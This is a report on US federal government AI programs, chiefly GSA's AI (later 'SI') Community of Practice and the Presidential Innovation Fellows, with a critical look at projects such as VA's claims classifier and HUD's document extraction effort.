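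The order got agencies to publish lists, which the community had no power to require. But the lists were not the library of lessons that Babitch had described. GAO found that most of the uses in the fiscal 2022 inventories were still in planning, and that agencies reported about 200 in operation. An official might learn from an inventory that another agency had a similar project, but still had to ask someone there whether it worked. The community was most useful for introducing officials to those people.

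### From AI to "SI"

The community has grown much larger since 2023. By early 2025, it had more than 12,000 members from over 100 federal, state and local agencies, and contractors could also join, according to GSA's *Community of Practice*.

In September 2026 the Trump administration adopted "Super Intelligence" as its term for AI, and GSA renamed the network the SI Community of Practice. GSA's *About the community* page still had the old name on June 1, and the new one was in use by October 23. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, but the community still deals with all kinds of AI.

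The community's place in the government has changed more than its work. It now belongs to GSA's Office of Governmentwide Policy instead of TTS. Its steering committee, which included two university experts in 2023, now consists of officials from seven federal agencies. GSA no longer lists the AI in Government Act among the community's legal authorities. It cites a 2022 law on AI training and more recent executive orders and White House budget office memos. Members still get a newsletter and can join working groups, and agencies present their projects at an online meeting GSA holds on the second Thursday of each month.

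## AI projects by fellows and GSA staff in civilian agencies

Officials could learn through the AI Community of Practice how another agency had built an AI tool, but they still needed someone to build their own. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program lent them people who could do that work, and GSA's Centers of Excellence teams, which included some fellows, did similar work for paying clients.

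### From the White House to GSA

Todd Park, then the US chief technology officer, co-created the fellowship in 2012 in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It moved to GSA in 2013. President Obama made it permanent in 2015 by executive order, which a later president could have revoked. In January 2017 he signed the TALENT Act, which wrote the program into law, so ending it outright would now take an act of Congress. According to Presidential Innovation Fellows' *2020 Impact Report*, the program grew from 40 fellows in 2019 to 62 in 2020. The report gives the growth as 70 percent, but those figures show a 55 percent increase.

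GSA and agency leaders first choose projects that matter to the agency or the country, and GSA recruits a new class of fellows each year to work on them. GAO described the fellows as mid-to-senior level entrepreneurs, executives and technologists who serve for 12 to 24 months. GSA lends, or "details," each fellow to a host agency, which usually reimburses GSA. Some fellows mainly advise the agency's leaders, while others write software. Either way, the agency can try out an expert without first creating a permanent job.

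### The turn toward AI

The 2021 class had 34 fellows at 22 agencies, and 12 of its 26 projects focused on AI. Fifteen of the fellows had deep technical expertise in areas such as computer vision and language processing, according to the program's executive director, Di Frances, in *Passion and Purpose*.

Justin Cole, a fellow, went to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to apply machine learning to loan data so that bank supervisors could spot credit risk. At the Labor Department, Maria Patterson was to write protocols to keep AI hiring tools from being biased against people with disabilities. Two fellows joined the Energy Department's AI office, one to develop its strategy and the other to work on countering hostile uses of AI. GSA kept Masha Danilova for its own AI office, to develop training and help guide the AI Community of Practice, whose first leader, Steve Babitch, was a former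 fellow. Much of this work would end in a strategy or a set of rules, so the number of AI projects doesn't show how many AI systems agencies got.

On December 3, 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on trustworthy AI, which required agencies to publish AI inventories. It also required the fellowship to identify priority areas of AI expertise and set up an AI track to attract experts from industry and universities to work temporarily at agencies.

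In December 2023 GAO rated this requirement "implemented". GSA officials told the auditors that they had created the track in March 2020, nine months before the order required it. The track, called "data strategy and AI", covered data management, machine learning and data science. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had also received its new data science fellows before the order, by October 2020. GAO's rating confirms that the track existed, but doesn't show how many experts it attracted or what they built.

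The same order required the Office of Personnel Management to list the government's job rotation programs and recommend how agencies could use them to gain AI expertise. By September 2023 the office had done neither.

### Sorting veterans' disability claims

VA received more than 1.5 million claims a year for disability compensation and pensions, and 65 to 80 percent of them came by mail or fax. Online claims could also be delayed because veterans describe their conditions in their own words. VA has to categorize each condition before it can determine which medical exams the veteran needs and who should review the claim.

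Nel Colón, a fellow who had spent a decade as a data scientist in industry, worked with VA's technology office on the Content Classification Predictive Service, software to do this sorting. Other VA programs could send it a veteran's words and get back the most likely category. If a veteran wrote "ringing in my ears", the classifier returned "hearing loss", and VA could arrange an appointment with an audiologist.

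The phrase "ringing in the ears" shares no words with the category "hearing loss", so a simple lookup table would miss the match unless someone had already entered the phrase. A machine learning classifier typically learns from descriptions that people have already sorted, so it can handle new wording. The two conditions are different, but the category only has to get the claim to the right examiner. The classifier did not decide whether a veteran had a condition or how much VA should pay.

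According to the Presidential Innovation Fellows report, the tool processed more than 400,000 claims without human intervention, a 24-fold increase, and saved $1.5 million in direct labor. That is about $3.75 per claim, or five minutes of staff time at, for example, $45 an hour. This saving is believable for a clerical step, but it's a small part of a process that can take months.

The 24-fold increase is harder to accept. Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Using machine learning to deliver veterans’ benefits faster* includes a chart of the share of claims that VA set up without manual work. That share rose nearly sixfold, from 6.9 percent in June 2019 to 40.5 percent in June 2020. For the number of such claims to rise 24-fold over the same year, the total number of claims would have had to quadruple. The chart is better evidence because it has dates and a clear measure. The classifier may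 not explain the whole increase, though, since VA was automating other parts of its claims work in the same period. VA also introduced software to read and route incoming mail, aiming to cut that step from ten days to one.

According to the program's figures, 98.2 percent of attempts to submit claims online failed, which can hardly be literally true. If 20 to 35 percent of 1.5 million claims arrived online, and only 1.8 percent of attempts succeeded, veterans would have had to make between 17 million and 29 million attempts a year, in a country with fewer than 20 million veterans. The figure may instead be the share of online claims that VA's systems could not set up without help from staff. If only 1.8 percent went through automatically at first, a 24-fold increase would bring the share to 43 percent, close to the 40.5 percent in the chart. This is a guess, but it would explain both numbers.

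Neither account of the project includes an accuracy rate. This is a serious omission because a wrong category could send a veteran to the wrong exam, and staff no longer checked these claims at that step.

### What became of the classifier

VA kept working on claims automation after Colón's project. Zachary Goldfine, a former fellow, led a VA team developing ways to read handwriting on forms and automate more of the process. Two fellows from the 2021 class, Kimberly McManus and Babatunde Oguntade, joined VA to work on automating decisions. In October 2021 the department created an Office of Automated Benefits Delivery, according to VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023).

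The original classifier seems to have fared less well. Nava, a contractor that helped build a newer classifier, described the system it improved on in *Accelerating disability benefits for Veterans with AI-powered claim classification* (2026). The older system needed a veteran's description to match an entry in a table exactly, and it failed on about a quarter of conditions. Colón's tool was supposed to solve this problem. *Automating The Backlog* (2025) lists the tool among VA's current systems, but gets its full name wrong. Nava's account is probably more reliable because Nava worked on the system itself. VA had most likely stopped using Colón's tool, at least for claims filed through its website, though Nava doesn't mention the tool or explain what happened to it.

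The new system checks the table first and uses machine learning only when it finds no match. This design is sensible because a table is dependable for familiar terms and the model only has to predict the rest. Nava reported that the share of conditions classified automatically rose from 74 to 100 percent, or nearly 20,000 more conditions a week, and that this saved 4,131 staff hours a year. That is about two full-time jobs, or 14 seconds per additional condition. The earlier saving of perhaps five minutes per claim probably included other clerical work, unless a typical claim listed some 20 conditions. The 100 percent figure includes every condition that receives a category, whether or not the category is correct.

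VA now has even more reason to automate. It processed a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in fiscal 2025, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* (2026). It also plans to use a separate machine learning tool, Automated Decision Support, for more types of claims, according to Nextgov's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026).

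### What counts as an AI project

The VA classifier was clearly AI, since it learned from data and did a job staff had done before. It is less clear whether other projects count as AI.

At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Gina Valo worked on three projects. The agency expected its regulatory review work to grow tenfold in a decade, and one project used machine learning to forecast that workload so managers could plan staffing. The agency was still setting it up in 2020, and the program did not compare any forecasts with the actual workload. Another project combined data from the FDA's separate centers into daily dashboards on COVID-19 tests, treatments and vaccines. The dashboards were probably more useful that year than the forecasting project, but they did not use AI. The third project analyzed how well COVID-19 tests performed in practice.

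The Transportation Department's CARMA platform is open-source software that lets automated vehicles from different makers communicate and coordinate, for instance on which one merges first. Researchers tested it in simulations, on one-twentieth-scale vehicles and on full-size ones. The fellow managed strategy and relations with partners, more than 100 of which committed to using the platform. CARMA was part of AI research, but the fellow's job was closer to running a research partnership than to building AI.

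VA's coronavirus chatbot had the simpler task of answering common questions. Callers to the department waited up to three hours, and the team found that most of them were asking the same few things. By December 1, 2020, the chatbot had handled more than 130,000 sessions. The program's account does not indicate that the chatbot learned from data, so it may have just matched questions to prepared answers. It would still count as AI under the AI Community of Practice's definition, which included rule-based automation.

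Fewer than 4 percent of users asked the chatbot to connect them to a person, which the Presidential Innovation Fellows report treats as a sign that the chatbot was reducing calls. Some of the rest may have given up, or closed the chatbot and phoned anyway. Call volumes before and after the launch would have been better evidence.

VA's data platform made AI easier to build, though it was not an AI system itself. Wanmei Ou helped the department create a cloud service where analysts could find data from different offices and the tools to study it. It went live in September 2020 after four months of development. VA's mental health office could then calculate how much of the time patients had a supply of each drug on hand. The calculation took less than 20 minutes, 88 percent less time than before. Poor data was one of the main obstacles to AI in government, so this kind of work may have helped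 later AI projects more than another chatbot would have.

### The housing department's paper files

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) received over 120 million pages a year in case binders, which are files of loan documents from mortgage lenders. GSA's Centers of Excellence staff proposed reading them with intelligent data extraction, a more advanced form of the software that turns scanned pages into text.

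GSA's *Intelligent Data Extraction Enables Agencies to Shift from Analog to Digital* (2019) explains the method. Staff first define the information they need, such as a borrower's name and income. The software finds it on the scanned pages, even in poor handwriting or crossed-out text, and puts it in a database. The agency keeps the original images. The method worked for forms with a fixed layout and for documents like invoices, which vary in layout but contain the same kinds of information. GSA acknowledged that no product could fully handle free-form documents such as letters.

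HUD probably never put the system into regular use. In September 2019, HUD and GSA asked companies for quotes to supply it (Edwards, 2019, *HUD Begins IT Modernization CoE Phase 2 Through Three RFQs*). The following February, the JAIC said GSA's staff had "designed" it. GSA's brochure *Cloud Adoption* instead uses the word "implemented", and puts the volume at over 100 million pages. But GSA and HUD announced the contract for digitizing forms and records only in June 2020, and GSA (2020) named the winner as Systems Engineering Solutions Corporation. At that point, HUD's chief information officer was still hoping to deploy "proofs of concept" using AI. HUD's *Phase 1 Key Accomplishments* lists analytics prototypes and trial online forms, but no data extraction system.

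HUD was also starting to need the software less. When its homeownership centers moved to telework in March 2020, the department adapted an online platform, FHA Catalyst, within days to receive some of the binders electronically, DS News reported. A later module let lenders submit binders online instead of mailing them, according to MBA NewsLink's *FHA Technology Initiatives Begin Bearing Fruit*. Stopping paper from arriving is usually better than building software to read it, although HUD could still have used the software on scanned documents that lenders sent electronically.

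HUD told GAO that it had no AI uses to report for fiscal 2022. HUD's *AI Inventory* (2024) lists one, a pilot begun in March 2023 to let staff search nearly 1,000 local housing plans with a chatbot. HUD may not have considered data extraction to be AI, and other agencies' inventories contained many errors. Still, if software were reading 100 million pages a year, its omission would be surprising.

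### Speed and ownership

The best argument for fellows is that they could start quickly, without waiting for a new round of contracts. Working with the Department of Health and Human Services, they launched telehealth.hhs.gov, a website about remote medical care, in less than two weeks, and VA's data platform took four months. GSA needed nearly a year after announcing the Centers of Excellence to choose the companies that would carry out its plans at the Department of Agriculture. The comparison is uneven, because building a website is a much smaller job than modernizing a department.

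The main worry, which GSA's guide to AI later raised about borrowed specialists, is that nobody may be able to maintain a tool once the fellow leaves. The program's answer was that 53 percent of fellows stayed in government. With 193 fellows recruited and 62 still serving, that would be about 70 people. This is a good result for a program meant to bring technologists into public service, but a fellow who leaves VA for a job at another agency counts as staying in government, even though VA loses the person who understood the system. The program did not report how many of the fellows' tools were still running two years later, which would be more useful to know.

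The telehealth website had a good handover. The Health Resources and Services Administration gave it a permanent home and funding in its offices for rural health and telehealth. A tool probably needs a permanent owner to last, but that isn't enough. VA had a continuing team for its claims work, yet the original classifier seems to have fallen out of use. The problem isn't limited to fellows' projects, since HUD had a GSA team and a contractor and may still have ended up without a working system.

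### The fellowship since 2023

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI named the fellowship as one way to recruit AI experts into government. The program brought in over 250 people between 2012 and March 2024, according to GSA's *New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI*. The program planned two classes for 2024, the second devoted entirely to AI.

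The AI class had 11 fellows at eight agencies, with projects on access to justice and the electric grid, MeriTalk reported. The 2021 class had 15 AI specialists, though it was not labeled an AI class. GSA's AI-focused fellowships drew more than 2,500 applications, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Presidential Innovation Fellows Tackle Federal AI in New Cohort*, though some may not have been for those 11 places.

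The fellowship survived the 2025 cuts, even though the TTS director had left it off his list of priorities. In April 2026 GSA named 17 new fellows, half as many as in the 2021 class.
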